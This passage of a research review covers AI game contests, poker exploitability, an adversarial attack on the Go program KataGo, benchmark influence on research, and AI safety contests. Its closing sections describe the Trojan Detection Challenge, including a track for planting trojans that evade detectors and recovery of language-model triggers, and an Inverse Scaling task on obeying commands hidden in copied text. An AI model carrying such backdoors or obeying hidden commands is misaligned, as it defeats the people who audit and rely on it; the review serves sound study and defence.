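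The organisers thought these matches were slightly unfair to the bots, which had been built to learn over thousands of games and might try risky openings in a short match. They had also forgotten to copy tscmoo's saved data after its first game, so the bot had no record that its opening had failed. But they also reported that although bots could beat some decent amateurs at first, these players needed only a game or two to spot the bots' mistakes and then won most of the remaining games.

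Two years later the Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat four bots, including one from Facebook, 4–0 in Seoul. *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming* (Tyson, 2017) reported that the four games took 27 minutes in total and that one bot performed 19,000 actions a minute.

### How to measure the worst case

A few matches against experts can reveal weaknesses, but they can't show how bad the worst one is. Poker researchers can sometimes calculate this as a strategy's exploitability, its loss to an opponent built to beat it. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, write it for two-player poker as

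(*b*₁ + *b*₂) / 2

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the average amounts that the best possible opponent wins per hand from each of the two seats. The calculation uses both seats because one has an advantage. A strategy with an exploitability of zero is a Nash equilibrium. It never loses on average, whoever the opponent is, though it may not win as much as possible from a weak one.

Most leading poker entries looked for such a strategy by regret minimisation. The regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what the player actually earned. The program adds up its regrets and chooses each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. Here is how this works in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss:

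| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after playing rock and losing to paper | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of playing it next | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total regret after playing scissors and losing to rock | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of playing it next | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the first round, paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so paper has a regret of 1 and scissors a regret of 2. When two copies of the program play each other for long enough, the chances of playing each move keep shifting, but their average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium of one third each. The poker version, counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps separate regret totals for every situation a player can recognise from their own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far.

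Even two-player Texas Hold'em was too big for this. Limit, the version with fixed bet sizes, has about 9 × 10^17 states. In no-limit, players can bet any number of chips they have, which gives over 10^160 decision points. Entrants therefore solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands and, in no-limit, allowed only a few bet sizes. They then used that solution in the real game.

### Two rankings in one poker competition

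The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which grew out of the 2006 contest and ran until 2018, ranked entries in two ways. According to Carnegie Mellon University, one ranking used total winnings, while the other, the instant run-off, repeatedly eliminated the entry with the lowest total. The run-off removes weak opponents early, so an entry has to compete well against the strong ones.

The 2012 no-limit poker contest raised the same puzzle as StarCraft. According to *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, an IEEE Spectrum account by a member of the University of Alberta team, the university's program, Hyperborean, never lost a match. It won the run-off but came second to Little.Rock on total winnings, because Little.Rock had taken more chips from weak entries.

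The gap could be much bigger. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017) gives scores in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. PokerBot5 averaged 327 on total winnings, so close to the winner's 330 that luck could easily have decided the order. But it came fifth in the run-off, losing an average of 209 to the four entries above it.

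Luck can also mislead organisers when they think they have removed it. Carnegie Mellon announced in February 2016 that its no-limit bot had come third in that year's run-off. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, later told entrants that a programming error had dealt the same sequence of cards in every extra match between the top four, so the thousands of hands gave about as much evidence as two independent matches. When the organisers reran the matches, Carnegie Mellon's bot came first.

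### The champion and the perfect opponent

Neither ranking measures exploitability. Johanson and colleagues calculated it exactly for several entries to the 2010 limit contest. A simple calculation would have taken ten years at three billion states per second, but they reorganised it to reuse intermediate results, so that it took just over a day on 72 processors. The finishing places below come from the Computer Poker Research Group (2010) at Alberta, and the losses are again in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

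| Entry | Place in 2010 | Loss to Rockhopper | Loss to a perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockhopper | First in run-off | | 300 |
| GGValuta | Second in run-off | 7 | 237 |
| Hyperborean | Third in run-off | 3 | 135 |
| PULPO | First on total winnings | 9 | 399 |
| Always folding | Did not enter | | 750 |

A player who always folds loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, alternately giving up a full big blind and half of one. Rockhopper won the run-off despite being more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean. PULPO was even more exploitable, but this was a sensible trade because its strategy gave up safety to win more from weak players. Johanson and colleagues add that an opponent who did not already know a bot's whole strategy would be unlikely to win as much as the bot's exploitability figure.

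The no-limit bots were far worse. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, couldn't calculate a perfect opponent for such a large game, so they built a simpler one:

1. It starts by treating all the hands the bot could hold as equally likely.
2. When the bot acts, it multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the bot would take that action with it. If the bot always raises with two aces and raises one time in ten with a weak hand, a raise makes the aces ten times as likely relative to the weak hand.
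3. It picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, and the opponent must put in 50 to call and has a 40% chance of winning. Calling gains the opponent 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10 chips on average, so it is better than folding.

This opponent won at least 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand from each of four strong bots, more than four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. In 2016, the margin in each match between the top three bots was less than 24 thousandths. Slumbot beat Act1 in that contest but lost more to the tailored opponent, about 4,000 thousandths per hand compared with Act1's 3,300. The 2016 winner was not among the four, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too.

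The leading bots had all solved simplified games in similar ways, so matches between them were a poor test of how much the simplification had weakened their play. The tailored opponent had an unrealistic advantage, because it could find out what the bot would do with every possible hand. But 3,180 is a minimum, and a smarter opponent might have won more. The method can also miss weaknesses completely. A restricted version of the tailored opponent lost 536 per hand to one experimental bot, although a perfect opponent with the same betting options would have won 90.

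High exploitability wasn't inevitable. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a nearly perfect strategy for the limit game. According to Lisý and Bowling, the strategy took more than 900 processor-years to compute and fills 11 terabytes.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is a good test of whether programs far above human level also have such weaknesses, because the best Go programs have beaten the top professionals for years. In this board game, players surround territory and capture stones by enclosing them.

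Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used reinforcement learning to train a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, but it was bad at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. This is another cycle, in which KataGo beats people, people beat the adversarial program, and the adversarial program beats KataGo.

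The main attack leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds the group. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help during the games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained KataGo on hand-made positions that showed the attack, trained it against a series of new adversaries, and replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

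The adversaries needed many practice games against the exact program they were attacking, which an ordinary opponent wouldn't get, so KataGo is still an extremely strong player by any normal standard. But no number of wins against ordinary opponents would have revealed the problem, and fixing one version of it did not fix the others.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science contests, launched Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess exhibition for language models. It was a knockout with at most four games per match, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, and OpenAI's o3 won. The organisers knew that so few games make a poor ranking. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised a separate ranking based on more than a hundred games between every pair of models, though Chessdom later quoted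 the organisers as saying "40+".

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the version from early 2026. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. A model received the position and the previous moves as text, and lost if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 1297 and o3 with 1009. The scale sets the weakest model at zero, so these ratings are not comparable with human chess ratings. Gemini 3 Pro's 28-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash means an expected score of about 54% against it, and its 316-point lead over o3 means about 86%.

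In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands. The organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped, which removes some of the luck. They ranked models by average winnings against the whole field, the same rule that had favoured PULPO and Little.Rock.

By November 2026 the platform had ten games and a combined ranking. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, explain that this ranking reduces every match to a win, a draw or a loss, so the amount won at poker no longer counts, and that it gives each game equal weight. It then uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each entry a strength γ and predicts that entry *i* will beat entry *j* with probability

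γ*ᵢ* / (γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*)

A single number per entry can't represent a cycle. The formula, fitted to the 2011 StarCraft results for the top three entries, ranks Skynet first and Aiur last. It predicts that Skynet will win 69% of its games against Aiur, but Skynet won 37%.

This could also affect which games the platform runs. To save money, the software schedules fewer games between two models once one can be rated above the other with more than 95% confidence, which cut the number of games by about 62%. A rough version of the same calculation on the StarCraft results gives 99% confidence that Skynet is better than Aiur, so the software would have cut back on the one pairing that contradicted the ranking. It is unclear how common cycles are among language models, but the published chess results include win rates for every pair, so readers can look for cycles there.

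Plomecka and colleagues give confidence intervals that allow for luck in the games already played. The intervals don't account for the choice of opponents, which can matter as much as it did for the copies of Aiur. Most companies in the February chess ranking had two or three models in it, and models from one company may well play alike.

Poker gives some idea of how a worst-case test might differ from a tournament. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against a poker-training company's program that plays close to an equilibrium strategy. All of the models lost. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 160 thousandths of a big blind per hand. GPT-4 lost 1,362, so the models had improved greatly in under three years. Slumbot, the last champion of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, had lost 194 to the company's program in 2022.

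By that comparison, GPT-5.3 plays about as well as a former champion. But a program's loss to one opponent is only the minimum for its exploitability, and the 2016 version of Slumbot lost about 4,000 to an opponent designed to beat it. A near-equilibrium program also fails to exploit some mistakes, like the random player in rock-paper-scissors. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable because they tend to play a given hand the same way every time. For instance, GPT-5.3 reraised with only its very best starting hands, so an alert opponent would know when to fold.

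The February results support the claim that Gemini 3 Pro usually beat the other models at chess when they all received the position as text and had no tools. They don't show that a determined opponent would find it hard to beat. They are even weaker evidence for the broader abilities that Google associates with the games. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says that Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion, tests the communication and negotiation that AI assistants need at work. A high rank shows that a model can persuade or outwit other language models in that game. Finding out whether it could do the same with colleagues or customers would require a test with people.

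Two of the ten games, checkers and Four in a Row, would allow a test that doesn't depend on the other entrants, because researchers have worked out the result of perfect play in both. The first player can always win Four in a Row, so the organisers could have a model move first against a perfect opponent and see whether it always wins.

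## Did the contests change what researchers worked on?

A contest can steer research even if its ranking is a poor guide to how well programs play. It can attract people to a problem, give them software, share the code of earlier entries, and set a target. The StarCraft and Mario contests left useful records of these effects, and computer chess has a much longer history to compare them with.

### Who entered the StarCraft contests

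The first AIIDE contest, in 2010, clearly changed what some researchers worked on, at least for a while. The contest's founder wrote in Game Developer, a trade website, that most of the entrants were at universities and many did not usually work on games. The Berkeley team that won with Overmind came from a group that studied natural language, and it used the contest to convince its adviser that StarCraft was an interesting problem.

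In *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition*, Churchill and Kelly (2019) count the entries to the three main tournaments up to that year. The table extends two of their series.

| Year | AIIDE (full game) | CIG (renamed CoG in 2019) | SSCAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 | | |
| 2011 | 13 | 10 | 50 |
| 2012 | 10 | 10 | 52 |
| 2013 | 8 | 8 | 50 |
| 2014 | 18 | 13 | 42 |
| 2015 | 22 | 14 | 46 |
| 2016 | 21 | 18 | 46 |
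| 2017 | 28 | 20 | 78 |
| 2018 | 27 | 27 | 72 |
| 2019 | 14 | 27 | 45 |
| 2020 | 13 | | 56 |
| 2021 | 10 | | 55 |
| 2022 | 11 | | 57 |
| 2023 | 9 | | |
| 2024 | 10 | | |
| 2025 | 11 | | |

Some of the rise at AIIDE came from a change in the rules. Čertický and Churchill (2017) explain in *The Current State of StarCraft AI Competitions and Bots* that the organisers planned to re-enter any bot that had won at least 30% of its games in 2016. In 2018, eight of the 27 bots were returning ones. But SSCAIT also grew by 70% in 2017, so there was probably real growth too. Blizzard had made StarCraft free that April, and Delft University of Technology had opened a course on it to more than 200 students. SSCAIT's organisers had also begun letting people vote on which bots played next on the live stream, so a programmer could quickly test a change against a particular opponent. Programmers updated at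 most two bots a week in 2015, but five or six a day by 2017.

DeepMind presented AlphaStar in January 2019, and AIIDE had about half as many entries that year as the year before. The two may be related. Churchill and Kelly ended their report by comparing their university's annual budget of 369 million Canadian dollars with DeepMind's losses of 761 million, and concluded that catching up was impossible.

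AlphaStar can't easily explain the whole fall, though. People registered 21 new or updated bots for AIIDE in 2019, more than the 19 that had competed in 2018. Ten of the 21 never took part, and nobody seems to have asked their authors why. The number of returning bots fell from eight to three, partly because Samsung and two other authors withdrew theirs, and this accounts for five of the 13 missing entries. CoG had as many entries in 2019 as in 2018, although some may have been old bots, since nearly half of its 2016 entries were. Entries had also fallen by half between 2010 and 2013, long before AlphaStar, and had risen after DeepMind announced its StarCraft project in November 2016.

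However, SSCAIT shrank by over a third at the end of 2019, and AIIDE has never recovered. AlphaStar may have discouraged people from finishing their bots, or newcomers from starting one. The competition was also getting harder. According to Churchill and Kelly, the top two bots of 2019 were stronger than any before them, and Samsung's 2018 winner would have come third.

Entry counts are an imperfect measure of what researchers do. By 2018, 16 of the 27 AIIDE bots came from people who listed themselves as independent, and only eight came from universities. Some of the independents may have been academics entering in their spare time, but the contest was evidently drawing many hobbyists. Their participation was good for the contest, but it made the number of entries weaker evidence of what researchers were working on.

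More contests don't necessarily attract more people either. The 2022 IEEE Conference on Games had a record 18 competitions, but three received no entries, according to the QMUL Game AI Group's summary of a discussion there. Possible reasons included the pandemic, poor advertising, and tasks that were too easy or too hard. Contests with large prizes at more prestigious conferences were also competing for the same people. The organisers recommended getting university teachers to use a contest in their courses, so that a whole class has a reason to enter. AI Wolf, a contest based on a social deduction game, runs a yearly workshop for 10 to 20 people, who then submit entries. Both methods recruit entrants directly, so the entries don't show that the topic would have attracted anyone by itself.

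### Mario's software outlived its contest

Entries to the main Mario track fell from 15 in 2009 to fewer than five in both 2011 and 2012, but other researchers were using its software for work that had little to do with the contest. Togelius and colleagues list papers on evolving behaviour trees and on measuring how entertaining a game is, all by people who had not entered. Dozens of AI courses used the software for assignments, and the organisers lost track of how many research teams had used it.

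The organisers had designed the software to be widely used. It was open source, fast and needed no other packages, and anyone who knew the programming language Java could have a working entry within five minutes. They blame themselves for the lack of entries, because they had no central place for results and people were unsure which version and settings each event had used. They considered the Ms. Pac-Man contest a better model, since it tested entries automatically through a website and kept its league table up to date. Another, simpler reason may be that researchers who could publish a paper using the software had little to gain from entering and risked finishing behind an A* program.

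It is hard to say whether the software would have spread without the contest, because the organisers built it for the event, which *New Scientist* and *Le Monde* covered. A 2016 *Game Developer* history of StarCraft research offers two comparisons. Researchers used Wargus, a free clone of an older war game, from 2004 but had no regular tournament. Their work eventually stagnated because they could test their programs only against a few fixed scripts, not against one another's. ORTS, a war game that researchers built, had a contest from 2006 to 2009. The contest began with four entries and grew each year, but the game had no expert human players to measure programs against.

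StarCraft had expert players and, from 2009, an interface called BWAPI that let programs play it. The AIIDE contest began the following year. Čertický and Churchill credit BWAPI with leading to numerous publications and making the tournaments possible. The contest may have increased that research, but it began so soon after BWAPI appeared that their effects are difficult to separate.

### What happened to the published code

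AIIDE required entrants to publish their source code from 2011, and in 2016 the organisers put the code and results of every AIIDE and CIG contest in one archive. Developers started to use the same components in their bots. The battle simulator in UAlbertaBot became a package called SparCraft, and other bots typically used it and a library for analysing the terrain. Another library, StarAlgo, provided a ready-made tree search for moving groups of units, much like the one in LetaBot.

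Developers also built new bots from whole existing ones. In the most striking case, a company started SAIDA from UAlbertaBot, a university's program, which saved the company some work. But tscmoo, the 2015 winner, used no outside libraries, and its developer wrote the battle simulator and route-finding from scratch.

The rule kept the Overmind team away and could have deterred others. AIIDE entries dropped from 17 to 13 when it took effect, but the contest also changed organisers and format that year. CIG provides a slightly better test, because it stopped requiring open source in 2015. If the rule had been deterring many people, entries should have jumped, but they only rose from 13 to 14, even though CIG had also begun to allow several entries per author. By then, few people seem to have stayed away because of the rule.

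Shared code can also narrow research. An entrant who starts from a working bot will usually improve its parts rather than question its design, much as most BASALT teams in 2021 modified the baseline. Researchers could use the StarCraft archive to measure how similar the bots became over time.

### One StarCraft track instead of four

The first AIIDE contest had four tournaments of varying complexity. The complete game was the most popular, with 17 entries, but the founder counted 28 participants in all, so around 11 must have entered only the smaller tournaments. From 2011, the contest ran only the complete game.

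This changed the kind of work that could win. Someone with a good new method for controlling battles now also needed a bot that could gather resources, build a base and scout. In a complete game, a bot often loses because of its weakest part, so fixing a bug in how it places buildings may win more games than a better combat algorithm. In contrast, researchers writing a paper usually improve one part and leave the rest alone.

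The 2019 winner, Locutus, fits this explanation. Its author told Churchill and Kelly that he had focused on the fundamentals, mostly building a large economy and an army of basic units. Nearly everything the bot did followed a fixed opening or a rule such as "if the enemy can make invisible units, build something that can detect them". He also chose some openings to exploit weaknesses common among bots, and those openings would be less useful against people.

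The missing tracks do not explain all of this, however. Most entrants had preferred the complete game when they had a choice, so the organisers were partly following them. Research on the smaller problems also continued outside the contest. Facebook's first StarCraft paper, in 2016, used reinforcement learning to control units in battle, a year before the company entered a bot at AIIDE. The remaining track still allowed unusual ideas. StarcraftGP used an evolutionary method to write complete bots in C++, and Čertický and Churchill describe these as the first bots not written by a human to enter an international competition.

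### Did tournaments narrow computer chess?

AI researchers have often compared chess to the fruit fly, the simple organism geneticists used to work out principles that apply to more complex ones. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) accepts the comparison in some respects but argues that pursuing tournament wins drew research towards a single method.

The mathematician Claude Shannon had described two approaches in 1950. A program could examine all plausible moves to a limited depth, or it could follow only the most promising lines much further, as strong human players do. Shannon preferred the second approach but explained only the first in detail. The first approach used minimax, which scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards to choose a move. Suppose White can either capture a pawn and then lose a knight to Black's best reply,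 or make a quiet move that keeps the material level. Minimax chooses the quiet move because the capture would leave White two points behind, counting a pawn as one point and a knight as three.

Ensmenger gives several reasons why this method took over. It was easy to program and hard to break, and it got better whenever computers got faster. Programmers could also adjust one part, such as the scoring of positions, without rewriting the rest. Tournaments and numerical ratings made each improvement visible at a time when much of AI had little progress to show. After a minimax program, Chess 4.0, won championships held by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the more selective approach. From 1980, a $100,000 prize was also on offer for the first program to beat the reigning world champion.

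IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, complained that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had bred fruit flies to race and ended up with "very fast fruit flies". Ensmenger agrees that computer chess produced little new theory. IBM dismantled Deep Blue soon after the match and never explained its workings to researchers' satisfaction, which Ensmenger suggests may have been a side effect of competing for large prizes.

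There is good evidence that tournaments narrowed chess research. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), a collection of conference panel statements, Jonathan Schaeffer complained that most work on chess programs had become engineering. He said that because faster programs won more games, people worked on making a program's move generator 10% faster instead of on programs that could learn. He added that after 30 years, nobody understood how errors in a program's chess knowledge interacted with its search.

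It is much less clear that chess narrowed AI as a whole, because search would probably have been central to the field without it. *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, traces the field's emphasis on search to a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the mid-1950s, about a decade before the first computer chess tournaments. The program proved theorems by searching a tree of possible steps. A* came from a project to plan routes for a robot.

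AI grew quickly while chess programmers were settling on minimax. A later column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, reports that the ACM's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, AI researchers lost interest in chess during the 1970s because minimax programs dominated it. Schaeffer described computer chess as a new field that was of little interest to the rest of AI. The tournaments therefore seem to have done more to separate chess from AI than to change what AI researchers worked on.

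Other members of the 1991 panel defended the competitions. Tony Marsland argued that 20 years of championships were a long series of experiments showing which methods worked, and that researchers in areas such as translation should compete in the same way. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine Deep Thought, gave an example of what such testing could reveal. Chess experts had repeatedly adjusted how the machine judged positions, but their changes brought no significant improvement and sometimes made it play worse. David Wilkins listed several ideas that had spread from chess to the rest of AI, including iterative deepening, in which a program searches one move ahead, then two, then three, until its time runs out.

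Wilkins nevertheless thought chess had become less useful and proposed a contest in which programs would receive the rules of a new game at the start of the match. Stanford's General Game Playing competition did this 14 years later.

In *The Laughing is Over* (Newborn, 2020), a longtime tournament organiser calls the ACM events "terrific catalysts for progress" and gives them much of the credit for the 1997 victory. This is compatible with Ensmenger's view, because tournaments could have helped programs beat the world champion while keeping researchers from discoveries they might have made with other methods. Unlike the victory, those missed discoveries can't be observed. Even Schaeffer misjudged the usual methods. He expected them to be inadequate against the champion for a long time, but they succeeded within six years.

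### Prizes and benchmarks

The statistical evidence about scientific prizes is better. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covers 405 prizes, including the Turing Award, and 11,539 research topics. It treats a topic as prizewinning if a winner had published at least ten papers on it. It matches each prizewinning topic with five topics from the same discipline that had not won a prize but had grown in the same way over the ten years before the prize.

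Jin and colleagues compared prizewinning topics with matched topics that had produced similar numbers of papers before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing on average 40% more papers a year than their matches. They also had 37% more new researchers and 33% more citations. The gap was larger for prizes that came with money, rewarded recent work or belonged to a single discipline.

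Differences in funding didn't seem to explain the growth. Among 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, prizewinning topics received about as much funding after the prize as before it, and no more than their matches had received beforehand. But Jin and colleagues describe their results as statistical relationships, not as proof that prizes cause growth. A prize committee may recognise that a topic is about to take off before the number of papers rises. These prizes also reward finished work, whereas a contest announces a target in advance. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate of a game contest's effect, though it makes it more plausible that public recognition draws people to a subject.

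Research on benchmarks is closer to the subject but has more trouble establishing causes. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the choice of test tasks can favour some types of model over others. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review, describes a possible example from Koch and Peterson. Several older methods, such as support vector machines, faded quickly after the deep learning boom around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that rewarded accuracy, which deep learning could reliably raise with more data and computing power. Researchers who needed a record score to publish in a prestigious venue were safer improving a proven method than inventing a new one. But the older methods might also have faded because deep learning was better for most purposes, in which case the benchmarks helped people notice.

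Having several benchmarks only partly solves the problem because researchers can pick the ones on which their own model does best, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas above small gains in rank. It adds that chance differences between training runs can be larger than the gains papers report, so researchers may sometimes be following noise.

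Some sponsors have set out to redirect research. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent over $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on FERET, a face-recognition challenge, to encourage work on a technology that the Department of Defense wanted. If more researchers then took up face recognition, it would be hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the challenge and how much to the sponsor's money and interest.

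### How to separate cause from effect

Game contests raise the same difficulty, because organisers tend to choose subjects that already interest people. Researchers had called for work on real-time strategy games in 2003 and published a paper on building AI for StarCraft in 2008, two years before the first AIIDE contest. In the Mario contest, level generation grew from six entries in 2010 to 11 in 2012 while the main track dwindled. But level generation was already a growing field and one of Togelius's main research interests, so this shift may not show that the contest influenced research.

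Many of the best-known game-playing systems also came from outside the contests, including AlphaStar and the Minecraft programs VPT and DreamerV3. The history in Game Developer lists the StarCraft tournaments among events that may have led to DeepMind's StarCraft project, but it also notes that many people expected DeepMind to try the game after its success at Go. We can't tell from the order of events whether the tournaments or the success at Go mattered more. Poker research was more closely tied to its contests, since the leading entrants used the same family of methods that later produced a nearly perfect strategy for the two-player limit game.

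Conferences could collect much better evidence by tracking the subjects of the contest proposals they accept and reject. Some accept only a few proposals, and reviewers presumably give similar scores to the last ones accepted and the first ones rejected. The subjects of those borderline proposals should have had about equally good prospects. If the subjects that got a contest had more papers and more new researchers five years later, the contest would be the likely reason. Choosing among the borderline proposals by lottery would make the comparison stronger.

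Organisers could separate the effect of a contest from that of its software by releasing the software for several games at once and randomly choosing which games get a contest in the first two years. The study would need many games, because a single popular paper can greatly change one game's figures. It should count papers that use the software as well as contest entries, because counting entries alone would miss most of Mario's influence.

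Records of individual people would help answer the question about AlphaStar. Organisers could publish how many people register and how many submit each year, and ask those who drop out why. Somebody could also check whether the entrants who left AIIDE in 2019 stopped working on StarCraft, moved to another game, or carried on without entering.

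## How should safety competitions and leaderboards be designed?

Organisers of safety contests have more reason than organisers of game contests to worry about entries that score well without doing what the contest was for. Nobody is harmed if a mediocre StarCraft bot wins a tournament. But if a safety contest looks for ways to tell whether a language model is lying, a company might rely on a flawed method because it won.

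### What experienced organisers advise

Julian Togelius, who co-organised the Mario contest, reviewed several recent competitions in *How to Run a Successful Game-Based AI Competition* and found that their success varied widely. To attract entrants, organisers should announce the next edition as soon as one ends, according to the QMUL Game AI Group's summary of the 2022 organisers' discussion. If they wait for a conference to accept their proposal, people may have only two or three months to build an entry. They should also be patient, since the contest for generating Minecraft settlements took three years to become popular. Its tutorial produces an entry that can't win but does something interesting, which gives beginners a reason to carry on.

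The same organisers warned that contests open to every method can produce quirky results, and that the more complex scientific approaches often fail in them. BASALT's organisers would probably agree.

CASC, a contest for programs that prove theorems, changes its rules cautiously. TPTP's *Competition Organization* advises organisers to "carefully and gently influence research", on the grounds that small changes to a contest lead to small changes in the programs. CASC's organiser posts the design online about five months before the contest and has a panel of three researchers.

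Changing a competition gradually suits theorem proving, where a correct proof stays correct. It is harder in AI safety, because models change quickly and anyone can train on last year's questions. A reasonable compromise would be to announce the format and scoring rule early and keep them stable, but write new hidden questions for each round.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. In 2022 a group of researchers offered up to $250,000 for sets of questions on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes 11 winning tasks. In one, models had to write a quote that began "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish with "fonder", as in the saying.

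An obvious way to cheat was to take easy true-or-false questions and swap the correct answers, so that better models scored worse. To check for this, the organisers gave a sample of questions from each winning task to people, whose answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time. The organisers also tested submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants couldn't win by picking questions that happened to confuse the public models.

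The contest received 99 submissions over two rounds, and entrants could use feedback from the first to improve their work for the second. Each of the 11 winners received a third prize of $5,000. The organisers awarded none of the larger prizes, in particular because many tasks did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world. They could withhold those prizes because they had set a fixed standard, whereas most game contests have to name a champion however weak the field is.

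Other researchers soon tried the tasks on larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks fell with model size but rose again in the largest models, though McKenzie and colleagues put the number at seven. Another winning task tested whether a model would obey a command hidden in text it was only supposed to copy. On that task, models improved with size up to a point and then got worse. The prize was therefore good at finding real weaknesses, but entrants had no reliable way to tell which ones would last.

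### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels in an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest with several tracks. The registration figures below come from CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023*.

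| Task | People registered | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell trojaned networks from clean ones | 175 | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Predict the attacker's chosen answer | 72 | 55.7 | 98.6 |
| Locate the trigger in the image | 53 | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Build trojans that avoid detection (lower is better) | 66 | 73.9 | 49.3 |

The first and last rows use AUROC, the chance, in percent, that a detector rates a random trojaned network as more likely to be trojaned than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50. The second row gives the percentage of correct predictions, and the third the overlap between the predicted and actual location of the trigger. Far fewer people competed than registered. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a later contest by the European Space Agency, reports at most 18 teams in the detection track.

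The last track was a form of public red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each entrant submitted 200 trojaned networks. A server checked that the trojans worked more than 97% of the time, ran three detectors on them, and scored the entry by whichever detector did best. All three detectors did no better than guessing on the winning entry. First place came with prize money, a talk at the conference workshop and an invitation to co-author the paper on the results.

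The organisers then used the second-placed team's method to build 1,000 new networks, half of them trojaned, and asked entrants to find the trojans. The top two teams scored 100. The attack had beaten known detectors but failed against new ones, much as the Go program KataGo could learn to stop a known attack but not the next one.

But a score of 100 may be weaker evidence of security than it seems. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a simple method works remarkably well on data from this contest and from TrojAI, a similar US government programme. The method picks about a thousand of a network's internal numbers, or weights, that tend to differ between clean and trojaned networks, multiplies each by a suitable factor and adds up the results. It never runs the network or looks for a trigger. However, it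 needs many labelled examples of both kinds of network, all with the same structure. Contest entrants had these, but a company that downloads a single suspicious network probably won't. TrojAI's evaluators evidently had a similar worry, since the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists experiments on how over-specialised its leaderboard detectors were.

The 2023 edition moved to language models and asked entrants to recover the pieces of text planted as triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the winning team's triggers produced the attacker's chosen output 98.7% of the time, but scored only 0.167 out of 1 for recovering the true triggers, barely above the best baseline's 0.131. Many pieces of text can set off the same output, so entrants could find one that worked without finding the one the attacker had planted. If the organisers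 had published only how often the triggers worked, the problem would have looked nearly solved.

*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a smaller contest that tested understanding more directly. The organisers planted four secret trojans in an image classifier and asked entrants to name the triggers using any method. Only five entries offered guesses.

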